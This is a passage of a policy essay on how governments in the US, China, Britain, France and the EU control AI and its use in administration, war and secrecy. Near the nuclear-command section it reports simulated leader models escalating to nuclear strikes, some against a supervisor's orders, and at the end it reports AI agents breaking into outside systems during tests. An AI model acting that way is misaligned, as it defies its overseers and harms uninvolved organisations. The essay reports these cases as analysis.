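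The inventory leaves out much of what matters for presidential control. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by OMB, the White House budget office, exempts the Defense Department from reporting and lets agencies group together many uses of ordinary commercial software. Brookings adds that the count excludes AI that DOGE deployed, so two of the best-known political uses, at Veterans Affairs and the NEH, probably never appeared.

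The budget office also narrowed the category of AI uses that gets the closest scrutiny. Agencies under Biden had to flag any use that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome affecting people's rights or safety, but under Trump they flag a use only if it is "the principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Some of these help FBI field offices rank threats. An agent may follow such a ranking nearly every time and still describe it as one factor among several.

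Federal agencies flagged 445 uses of AI as high-impact in the 2025 inventory. For more than 85 per cent of those in operation, agencies left out some of the risk information that the budget office requires, such as details of testing, monitoring or appeals. They may have done the tests without reporting them, but a person who lost a benefit still could not learn from the inventory how well the system worked.

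The number of inventory entries is also a poor measure of how much people use AI. Rozenshtein cites a ninefold rise in federal uses of generative AI, which includes chatbots and other systems that produce text or images. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports a matching rise at 11 selected agencies, from 32 entries in 2023 to 282 in 2024. But a tool for ten people and a chatbot for a whole department each count as one entry. FedScoop reports that by summer 2026 millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under government-wide deals, a much larger change than the inventory suggests.

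Whether agencies' use of AI saves time is uncertain. GAO collected agencies' own accounts of benefits and problems, and other federal claims mostly rely on staff estimates. Controlled trials are hard to find. A useful one would give an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of an agency's caseworkers, then compare how many cases each group finished and how many of its decisions were reversed on appeal. Without counting reversals, an agency could mistake careless work for saved time.

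The government may also lack the people to build anything more ambitious. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, it advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Contractors worked on 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI uses whose developers agencies identified. Nearly 60 per cent of AI uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

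### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the day he signed the Accord with six AI companies, Trump ordered an AI chatbot for America.gov as a single entry point to federal services. According to Crowell & Moring, it will cover online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Agencies keep their own records and their power to decide cases, so the chatbot may help someone apply for a benefit, but under the order it should not grant or refuse one. That makes it an efficiency measure, although whoever writes its instructions can influence what millions of people learn about their rights.

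The order requires a policy of zero data retention. This makes it harder for officials to build profiles from people's questions, which should reassure someone such as an immigrant asking about food aid. But it could leave a person who got a wrong answer with no proof of what the chatbot said. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused disability payments to a man who had lost them by following a federal employee's bad advice. Someone who relies on a mistaken chatbot would probably fare no better. A chatbot could also give the same wrong answer about eligibility to everyone who asks the question, whereas a human adviser misleads one person at a time.

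### Privacy, records and reasons

Federal employees sued over OPM's email system because a 2002 law requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of new systems. OPM's lawyers replied that the duty covers only data about the public, according to Government Executive (2025). OPM published an assessment anyway and asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot. The judge refused an emergency order against the system. The assessment described employees' replies as "explicitly voluntary". When replies to the weekly emails became mandatory, OPM replaced the assessment with a version that omitted the claim, FedScoop reports. The lawsuit forced OPM to document the system but did not stop the weekly emails.

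The Privacy Act of 1974, a stricter law, limits who inside an agency may see personal records. In June 2025 a federal judge in New York found that OPM had probably violated the act by opening personnel files to DOGE staff, and restricted their access. The Supreme Court's Social Security order the same month suggests that these restrictions may not last if the administration appeals.

OPM missed the deadline for all eight of its auditors' written requests and answered six of them incompletely. Officials repeatedly interrupted two demonstrations of the system, and in the first, the interruptions kept the specialist who ran it from answering questions. The auditors blamed some of the delay on the loss of experienced staff. OPM agreed in principle to improve its handling of audits but rejected the auditors' other five recommendations, partly because it had already closed the system. It defended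 the system's hasty launch by arguing that any large employer can email all its staff.

OPM also told the auditors it had "no continuing need" to keep the system's records. That alone does not allow it to destroy them, because the Federal Records Act requires a schedule approved by the National Archives. The auditors said they would check how OPM shut down the system. Outsiders have had even less success with DOGE. In June 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the questions a watchdog group could ask DOGE in a lawsuit over whether it must answer public requests for documents.

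The duty to give reasons is a stronger check when an agency changes a rule. In July 2025 a DOGE presentation, obtained by the Washington Post, proposed using AI to review about 200,000 federal regulations and scrap about half of them. If carried out, the plan would centralize control on a large scale, because one team would choose the targets for every agency. But in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, just as it must for making one. AI can find rules to repeal and draft explanations in minutes, but an agency must usually publish its proposal, answer the important public comments and defend the result in court.

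Using AI to draft an explanation after officials have already decided is especially risky. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. A log in which an official asks a chatbot to justify a decision already made would be similar evidence.

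Judges have also begun to treat careless use of AI as a reason to disbelieve officials. In November 2025, in a case about immigration agents' use of force in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis noted that one agent had asked ChatGPT to write a report from a brief sentence and some images. She thought this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain inaccuracies in their reports. The agent used ChatGPT to save himself time, and there is no sign that his superiors told him to.

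### The power to dismiss agency heads

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court gave presidents more direct control of the executive branch than any AI system has so far. Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, saying that keeping them was "inconsistent" with his priorities, although Congress allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Six justices held that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

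Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who cannot answer to voters for subordinates he cannot remove. He thought independence often makes an agency more subservient to Congress rather than less political. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed commissioners, argued that Congress should be able to set reasonable limits on removal. Roberts answered that her view would let Congress remove the Commerce Department or most of the Justice Department from the president's control.

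The ruling probably reaches most similar commissions. The Congressional Research Service expects it to cover those that can sue in federal court, issue binding rules and decide claims (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*). The Court left open whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. In a separate case the same day, it held that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve governor the chance to argue against her dismissal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

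In 1946 Congress protected the atomic energy commissioners from dismissal in the same words it had used for the FTC. If Congress now created a commission to license frontier models and gave its members the same protection, the president could probably still dismiss them at will. The FTC's inquiry into AI companies is already run by officials he can remove. Rozenshtein's proposed independent inspector general for AI would face the same problem, at least if the inspector could give binding orders.

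The ruling does not strip protection from ordinary civil servants, but the administration has been reducing their protection separately. A rule that OPM finalized in February 2026 lets the president move an estimated 50,000 jobs that influence policy into a category with far weaker protection from dismissal. In the earlier calculation, *Slaughter* and this rule raise the penalty for defying the president but do not make defiance easier to detect.

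### How little of this is central control by AI

Nothing in the public record resembles Rozenshtein's main proposal, in which officials clear their decisions with a model of the president's views. There is no sign that the weekly reports improved obedience. Most known uses of AI help an agency do work it already did.

DOGE's power came mainly from the president's backing and from access to other agencies' systems. Rozenshtein expects AI to make the bureaucracy obey, but at the NEH, AI let outsiders work without the bureaucracy. This works better for cancelling things than for running them, because anyone can end a grant without understanding it, while paying a pension correctly still takes people who know the rules or software that applies them.

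The documented scale is small, although the secrecy around DOGE may hide more. Millions of officials have been typing their questions and drafts into a few chatbots, and a president who wanted to monitor officials closely would now have better material than five bullet points a week. Whether he could read those records would depend on the contracts with the companies, each agency's settings, and privacy law, which judges have so far enforced unevenly.

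## War, secrecy and emergencies

The privacy and procedural rules that have slowed federal agencies at home are much weaker in war. The president commands the armed forces, judges rarely overrule military decisions, and officials can classify most of the evidence. The bomb's power also lay mainly in war, so the nuclear analogy for AI should be strongest there.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes it even harder to hold governments to account for national security decisions, which are already their least open. The outer box is official secrecy, and the inner box is the AI system, whose designers cannot fully explain how it reaches an answer. A senator with the right clearance can get past the secrecy and still learn little about the system's reasoning. Faiza Patel (2025), reviewing the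 book for Lawfare, found this argument amply supported.

Nuclear weapons were secret, but members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could ask a physicist why a design worked and have another physicist check the answer. A military AI model can be both secret and hard to explain. If it ranks one building above another as a target, it can generate a reason on request, but that reason may not match how it produced the ranking.

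Secrecy around military AI has grown since 2018. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how American forces choose targets, with a chapter on AI. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018. Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security also ordered a classified annex. Cyber operations are even more secret. In 2018 Trump signed a classified directive that let him delegate approval of cyberattacks to the defence secretary. The White House refused to give Congress a copy, and legislators had to demand it in the following year's defence act.

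The opacity of an AI weapon matters less than the black box metaphor suggests. Officials can test the weapon against realistic targets and count its mistakes without knowing how it works, and a general's intuition is also hard to inspect. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft defence bill takes this approach. The bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of how its systems select targets and to set up a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check the systems, but the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

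Software may soon help decide what stays secret. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that officials blame outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction". A fast system could release a backlog of old papers that nobody has time to read. But officials are cautious because they have more to fear from a leak than from needless secrecy, and a system trained on their past decisions will probably copy that caution.

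### Emergencies that do not end

Presidents gain extra powers in emergencies, some from statutes and some from their own reading of the Constitution. Rozenshtein argues that AI could make those powers permanent. Courts have usually deferred to presidents in a crisis, from Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports to the internment of Japanese Americans. In his view, the main limit was that emergencies were rare and temporary, and AI removes it by letting hostile states attack power grids, banks and water systems more often than defenders can cope with. In his hypothetical example, an attack is over in 48 hours, but the government keeps the monitoring of network traffic and payments that it set up in response, and each new crisis adds to it. The president's own AI systems might also judge whether a threat amounts to an emergency.

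He counts more than 40 national emergencies in force, which weakens part of his argument, because emergencies were routinely being extended long before AI. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Under a 1976 law, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. From 2001 to 2018, the United States ran most of its export controls under a declared emergency because Congress had let the underlying statute expire.

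The wording of each statute has been a firmer limit. In his October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein cited Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power. Four months later the Supreme Court held that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise them. Judges have also ruled against presidents over wartime detention, though slowly. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) the Court let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention, more than six years after the first arrived.

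Practical limits have also constrained executive power, and Rozenshtein's argument is stronger here. A government that wanted to watch every payment in the country used to need a huge number of clerks. As Garry Wills argued, the bomb also kept the United States on a permanent war footing, but that meant bombers, bases and radar stations. Cyberattacks travel through privately owned computers inside the country, so defending against them permanently means monitoring those computers permanently.

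Ordinary export law was enough for Trump to take Fable 5 off the market without declaring an emergency. AI systems broke into outside organisations several times in 2026, and he responded mainly with a voluntary accord and a new task force. Where Congress has already given officials broad discretion, a president has little reason to declare an emergency.

Rozenshtein suggests that emergencies should expire after 30 or 60 days without renewal. That would change a great deal only if each renewal needed a vote in Congress, because the president can now renew emergencies himself.

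### Who decides to fire

Presidents reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, and engineers later fitted the weapons with coded locks so that subordinates could not detonate them on their own. Military AI instead moves decisions away from the president. The Pentagon classifies weapons by the role left to a human operator, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains.

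| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets that the weapon will attack | Human in the loop |
| Supervised | Watches the weapon and can stop an attack | Human on the loop |
| Fully autonomous | Switches it on, after which it selects and attacks targets alone | Human out of the loop |

American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that claimed otherwise. The governing document, Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration last updated in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service interprets this to mean that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. Senior Pentagon officials have to review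 most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need. The president has no role in these reviews.

The White House gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June to issue a new version of the directive, and told him to review it every year and respect the chain of command. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a more basic gap, the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

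The April targeting doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it raises the possibility of "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future wars. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is about future systems and the Pentagon was describing current ones.

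Much of the pressure to delegate comes from the number of decisions. If a force of drones attacked 1,000 targets in a day and the president spent one minute on each, he would need nearly 17 hours. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, so attacks on that scale are realistic.

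Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring such weapons into all the services. It is still a plan, with a target date of October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials set nearer deadlines two months after the announcement. The president could create the command under existing law and tell Congress up to 60 days afterwards, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Congress might have to pass a law to give the command the budget powers Hegseth wants.

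Smaller rules have a similar effect. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on drone defences that Hegseth signed two days before that speech. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo doesn't change the rules on firing, but officials will refuse requests less often if they have to justify refusals and not approvals.

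Cyber operations could leave the president out of the decision altogether. Rozenshtein describes a foreign AI probing the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. In under a second, a military AI picks a counterattack that existing orders permit, and within three minutes it has disabled the other side's air defences. An officer hears of it at 3:51, and the president learns of it at breakfast. The scenario is hypothetical, and nothing public shows that any president has approved orders so broad. Congress, though, could also lawfully be told only afterwards, because the Pentagon has 48 hours to notify congressional committees of a sensitive cyber operation.

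Presidents have never approved most targets. When Lyndon Johnson chose bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch with his advisers, his generals resented it. An officer can refuse an unlawful order or notice that a situation has changed, whereas software will apply the president's rules to every engagement. An update can also change those rules across thousands of weapons at once. Delegating to software could therefore give a president more control over general policy than he has ever had with soldiers, but almost none over any one attack.

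Advanced AI may also make it easier for a president to fight without Congress. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires him to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 Barack Obama's lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced so little danger. In autumn 2025 the Justice Department made a similar argument about strikes on suspected drug boats, which the military carried out mostly with drones. If the argument succeeds, the 60-day limit will rarely apply to wars fought by machines.

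### The pull towards automation in nuclear command

Eisenhower delegated even nuclear authority, letting commanders fire without him if they could not reach him in time. Later presidents could take that authority back, partly because missile submarines would survive a surprise attack and leave time to decide. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI might expose submarines and mobile missiles through better sensors and analysis, reviving the fear of losing everything in a first strike. But AI would also help to hide them, for instance by running decoy underwater vehicles that imitate a submarine. Some American analysts already want an automatic system to guarantee retaliation, like the semi-automated one that Russia has reportedly kept from Soviet times.

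In 2024 the Biden administration barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's AI memorandum and its associated guidance. The public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex may. Congress declared in the 2025 defence act that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The Senate's draft for 2027 would go further and prohibit AI from making any decision to launch. Liang notes that it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

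There is some evidence for caution about relying on AI advice in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear strikes. A later study of 12 models found that some launched a nuclear strike against a supervisor's orders. These models are now well out of date, and their choices in a simulation had no real consequences. But a president who relied on such a system for advice would be choosing from options it had already narrowed.

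### A line that rivals cannot see

When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected the radioactive debris on paper filters. Despite this evidence, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it until they saw more intelligence. An explosion was clear enough for the Non-Proliferation Treaty to define a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. South Africa secretly built six bombs and admitted it only in 1993, after dismantling them, but a government could usually tell when a rival had acquired the bomb.

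The Modern War Institute essay argues that no air filter will detect the first superintelligent AI, and that even its makers may take time to recognise it. Inspecting AI systems poses a similar problem. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system is dangerous before it does something dangerous.

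Governments have still tried to set thresholds for advanced AI. One threshold in China's draft export rules is 10²⁶ training operations. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, in two years a developer could match a model that just reaches that threshold today with an eighth as many operations (1.25×10²⁵), and the threshold would not cover the new model. The NSA's classified hacking tests measure a model's capabilities more directly, but only the executive can see the results.

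A president judging an AI model has more discretion than Truman had over the Soviet nuclear test. Nobody could reasonably deny the test once the evidence was in, but outsiders could not settle the argument over Fable 5. A president can therefore announce that a model has crossed a line, or that it hasn't, with little risk of contradiction.

### The nearest thing to a controlled weapon

The AI models best at hacking come closest to the nuclear weapons restricted in 1946. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its first Mythos model only to selected organisations, mostly technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software. It also restricted Mythos 5, and OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

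AI companies chose much of the access list themselves, whereas Truman never had to ask a manufacturer who else had the bomb. Anthropic picked the first Mythos users before the government had a process for doing so. Under Trump's June order, officials help select early users only if the developer agrees to take part. The Commerce Department could block foreigners from using Mythos 5 only while its export controls were in force.

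The purpose of restricting access also differs from the nuclear case. Developers restrict a hacking model to give defenders a head start, so defenders need to use it quickly, before open-weight models catch up.

Until then, the few organisations with access may include government agencies such as the NSA. A model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair them or a spy exploit them. Since the Obama years, officials from several agencies have met privately to decide which flaws the government will report to the software's maker and which it will keep for its own use. These officials all work for the president, and better models find more flaws that they can choose to keep.

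## Governments outside the United States

An American president faces independent courts, a Congress that writes the laws, and companies that can sue him. Xi Jinping, who leads both China's government and its Communist Party, faces no such checks. Where even he struggles to control AI, the cause is probably the technology rather than the American constitution.

### What Beijing controls

The Chinese state built its atomic bomb, first tested in 1964, in its own institutes and factories, but most of China's AI comes from private companies, which officials supervise at several points.

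Since August 2023, a company has had to register a generative AI service with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion. That covers nearly every chatbot. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company tests the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

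Chinese officials have the power to approve AI models in advance, which Congress has never given a president. But the approval test mainly concerns a model's output, especially on politics, and much less whether the model can hack into a bank. The rules also exempt research and products that the Chinese public cannot use, and they do not clearly cover a developer that only publishes model weights.

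The party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to support the branch's activities. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Outsiders can rarely tell how often this changes a decision, but they can more easily see what happens to a company that displeases officials. In November 2020 regulators halted the $34 billion listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading began. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech ten days earlier. By contrast, Anthropic was able to complete a larger listing while it was suing the Pentagon.

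Since early 2026 Chinese officials have also required some AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before travelling abroad. In 2025 the government had reportedly only advised AI executives against visiting the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China has long restricted its nuclear scientists in this way. In September 2026 officials began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. The same month the government introduced exit bans for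 citizens it considers a danger to the country's industry or technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

These limits address the risk that AI researchers will take valuable knowledge to a rival. An American president can refuse a foreign researcher a visa, but he has no comparable way to keep American researchers at home. The Chinese policy may lead ambitious engineers to leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at attracting talent back, but "it now seems these might be one way journeys".

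Chinese officials also influence which chips companies buy. Trump said they had kept out Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". Chinese chipmakers now hold 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI accelerators, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by The Decoder. The policy has slowed some developers. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and its next model was late.

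The Chinese government also has a principal–agent problem with its AI companies. Gizmodo reported, and InternetUA repeated, that in September the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude. Officials would not have needed to investigate if they could learn everything that went on inside the leading companies through party branches and registration.

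### What Beijing gives up with the weights

China's government has encouraged open release. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, the country's cabinet, backed open-source communities and encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' degrees. The policy helps Chinese firms win foreign users who might not trust a Chinese cloud service, and lets companies short of chips spread their models without having to run them for every user.

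In return, Beijing loses the ability to do what the Commerce Department did in June, because it cannot withdraw Kimi K3 from a foreign bank or army that has already downloaded it. It also loses control over the model's answers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. A Chinese citizen who got round the country's internet controls and had the hardware could run that version at home.

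China's draft export licensing rules of October 2026 suggest that officials now want a say in whether the most powerful model weights go abroad. They can probably enforce such a rule better than a US president could, since a Chinese developer could not expect a court to treat publication as protected speech. For now, Beijing has much more control than Washington over companies and their staff, but less over foreigners' use of its companies' best models.

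The difference is larger for power than for control. A Chinese founder who publicly refused to let the army use his model for two purposes, as Amodei did with Hegseth, could not expect a judge to protect him. American law did far more than anything about AI to make Anthropic's refusal possible.

### Two more leaders who can launch alone

The British prime minister and the French president can each order a nuclear strike without anyone else's vote. The prime minister's authority rests on convention, and each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The French president's authority goes back to a decree of January 1964. Neither country's parliament created the rule by statute, and neither did Congress in the United States. The similarity across such different constitutions suggests that the nature of the weapon is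 a large part of the reason for one-person command. But nuclear weapons don't make one-person command inevitable, since Pakistan assigns the decision to a committee.

Neither leader has anything like this authority over frontier AI, because the best models their governments use are American. Britain also depends on the United States for its nuclear force. It owns its warheads but draws its Trident missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, estimated that the force would last months rather than years without American cooperation. Missiles already at sea would still work in the meantime, whereas foreign users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours when the Commerce Department acted against the models.

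About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos 5 before that order, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. They used it to find flaws in systems that run services such as power, water and hospitals. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, sought an exemption for his country and that Washington's answer was "zero chance". The European Union also tried and failed to get the model, at least to study it, according to a commentary in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, *Vrcholný pracovní oběd šéfů AI firem a lídrů ekonomicky vyspělých zemí G7*.

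At the G7 summit in Évian that week, President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American admission that frontier models could be dangerous but called the ban "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also warned that American companies would lose value if Washington could switch off their products. Some delegations discussed with Commerce Secretary Lutnick a "trusted partner" status that would have exempted allied countries and firms from such bans, but the summit ended without an agreement.

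### Britain's testers lose their access

Britain's main asset in frontier AI is the AI Security Institute, which has tested most of the leading American models before release. Its annual budget of about £66 million is less than Anthropic earned on an average day between January and September 2026.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without first giving it to AISI. The institute had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it the same month. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The Cabinet Office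 had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean for Britain.

Later that month it emerged that the Trump administration had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Greek news site Reporter, citing Politico, traces the request to the White House's national cyber director. In October the White House restored access after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. As with GPT-5.6, American officials got what they wanted by asking, but this time a foreign government lost access as a result.

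The institute's expertise may have helped Narayan's case, since Washington benefits from its findings, but Britain got the access back as a favour. Meanwhile, Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer, was presenting Britain to the United Nations as an "honest broker" on AI rules. That role is hard for a government that needs one side's permission to examine the AI product.

At home, dependence on American models affects a prime minister's hacking and defence agencies most, because an older model can miss a software flaw that a newer one would find. It matters much less for running the civil service. Since January 2025 the British government has offered its officials a set of AI tools called Humphrey. The Guardian reported that Humphrey relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If an American order cut off all of these models, officials could move most of that work to open-weight models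 within weeks or months, with some loss of quality.

A prime minister with a large majority also faces fewer legal obstacles than a president, because Parliament can change almost any law and British courts cannot strike down its statutes. An American supplier's terms of use might therefore be a more valuable check in Britain than in the United States, but they would be an unreliable one. The surveillance ban that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon protected only Americans, so it did nothing for British citizens whose messages American agencies might read.

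### Mistral as a national asset

France has an AI developer of its own, Mistral, which Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded in Paris in 2023. The public investment bank Bpifrance was among its early backers, and President Macron has promoted it personally. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang told him that Mistral needed the support of France's biggest companies, Macron asked which ones and offered to call them, according to a Politico investigation retold in 24 Chasa's *Макрон издигна водещият европейски конкурент на OpenAI*. BNP Paribas, Orange, the railway company SNCF and the defence company Thales then expressed interest in a partnership between Mistral and Nvidia.

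The June ban made Mistral more attractive to customers who feared another cut-off, as Observer's *Arthur Mensch’s Mistral Is Europe’s Best Bet for Sovereign A.I* (2026) notes. In September the company raised €3 billion from investors including the European Union and Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, a little over 1 per cent of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. The French government announced €655 million for AI in June, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called derisory beside American spending. The €655 million would pay for about a week of the computing Anthropic has agreed to buy from SpaceXAI, once all of that capacity arrives.

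Mistral also depends on American hardware. Lautier reports in *Macron, meilleur VRP de Mistral ?* that its computing service was to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, they equal 45,000 H100s. The training run that takes 160,000 H100s three months would take them more than ten months. Microsoft has also committed to use part of Mistral's capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). An American export order could not easily stop chips already running in Europe, but it could delay delivery of the next generation.

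The French state has limited formal control over Mistral. In July a parliamentary report proposed a "golden share" that would give the government a say in any sale of the company. French law already lets the economy minister block foreign takeovers of AI companies, so the share would add less than it might seem. It would also be much weaker than the Chinese state's stake in ByteDance's subsidiary, which came with a board seat. Macron has influenced Mistral mostly through introductions and public money, and his successor, who will be elected in 2027, may be less interested in the company.

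A French president could offer his army a capable model that Washington cannot switch off. Mistral publishes the weights of Medium 3.5, so the army could keep running it even if the company were sold. Building a military programme around it has been harder. France sought European money for Arcadia, a command-and-control project involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, but failed to win it because the project looked too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

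### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a nuclear role even though it has no army or nuclear weapons. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community formally owns the fissile material in civilian use in its member states, and the Commission's inspectors check it. Users keep the right to use and consume the material they hold, so Euratom's ownership resembles the US government's ownership under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 only formally.

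Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has given the Commission strong powers over companies, though not ownership of anything. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. In serious cases the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

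The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. In September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission was building secure facilities to test them itself.

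Over the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations' systems during tests. The European Commission questioned both companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked whether the incidents had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

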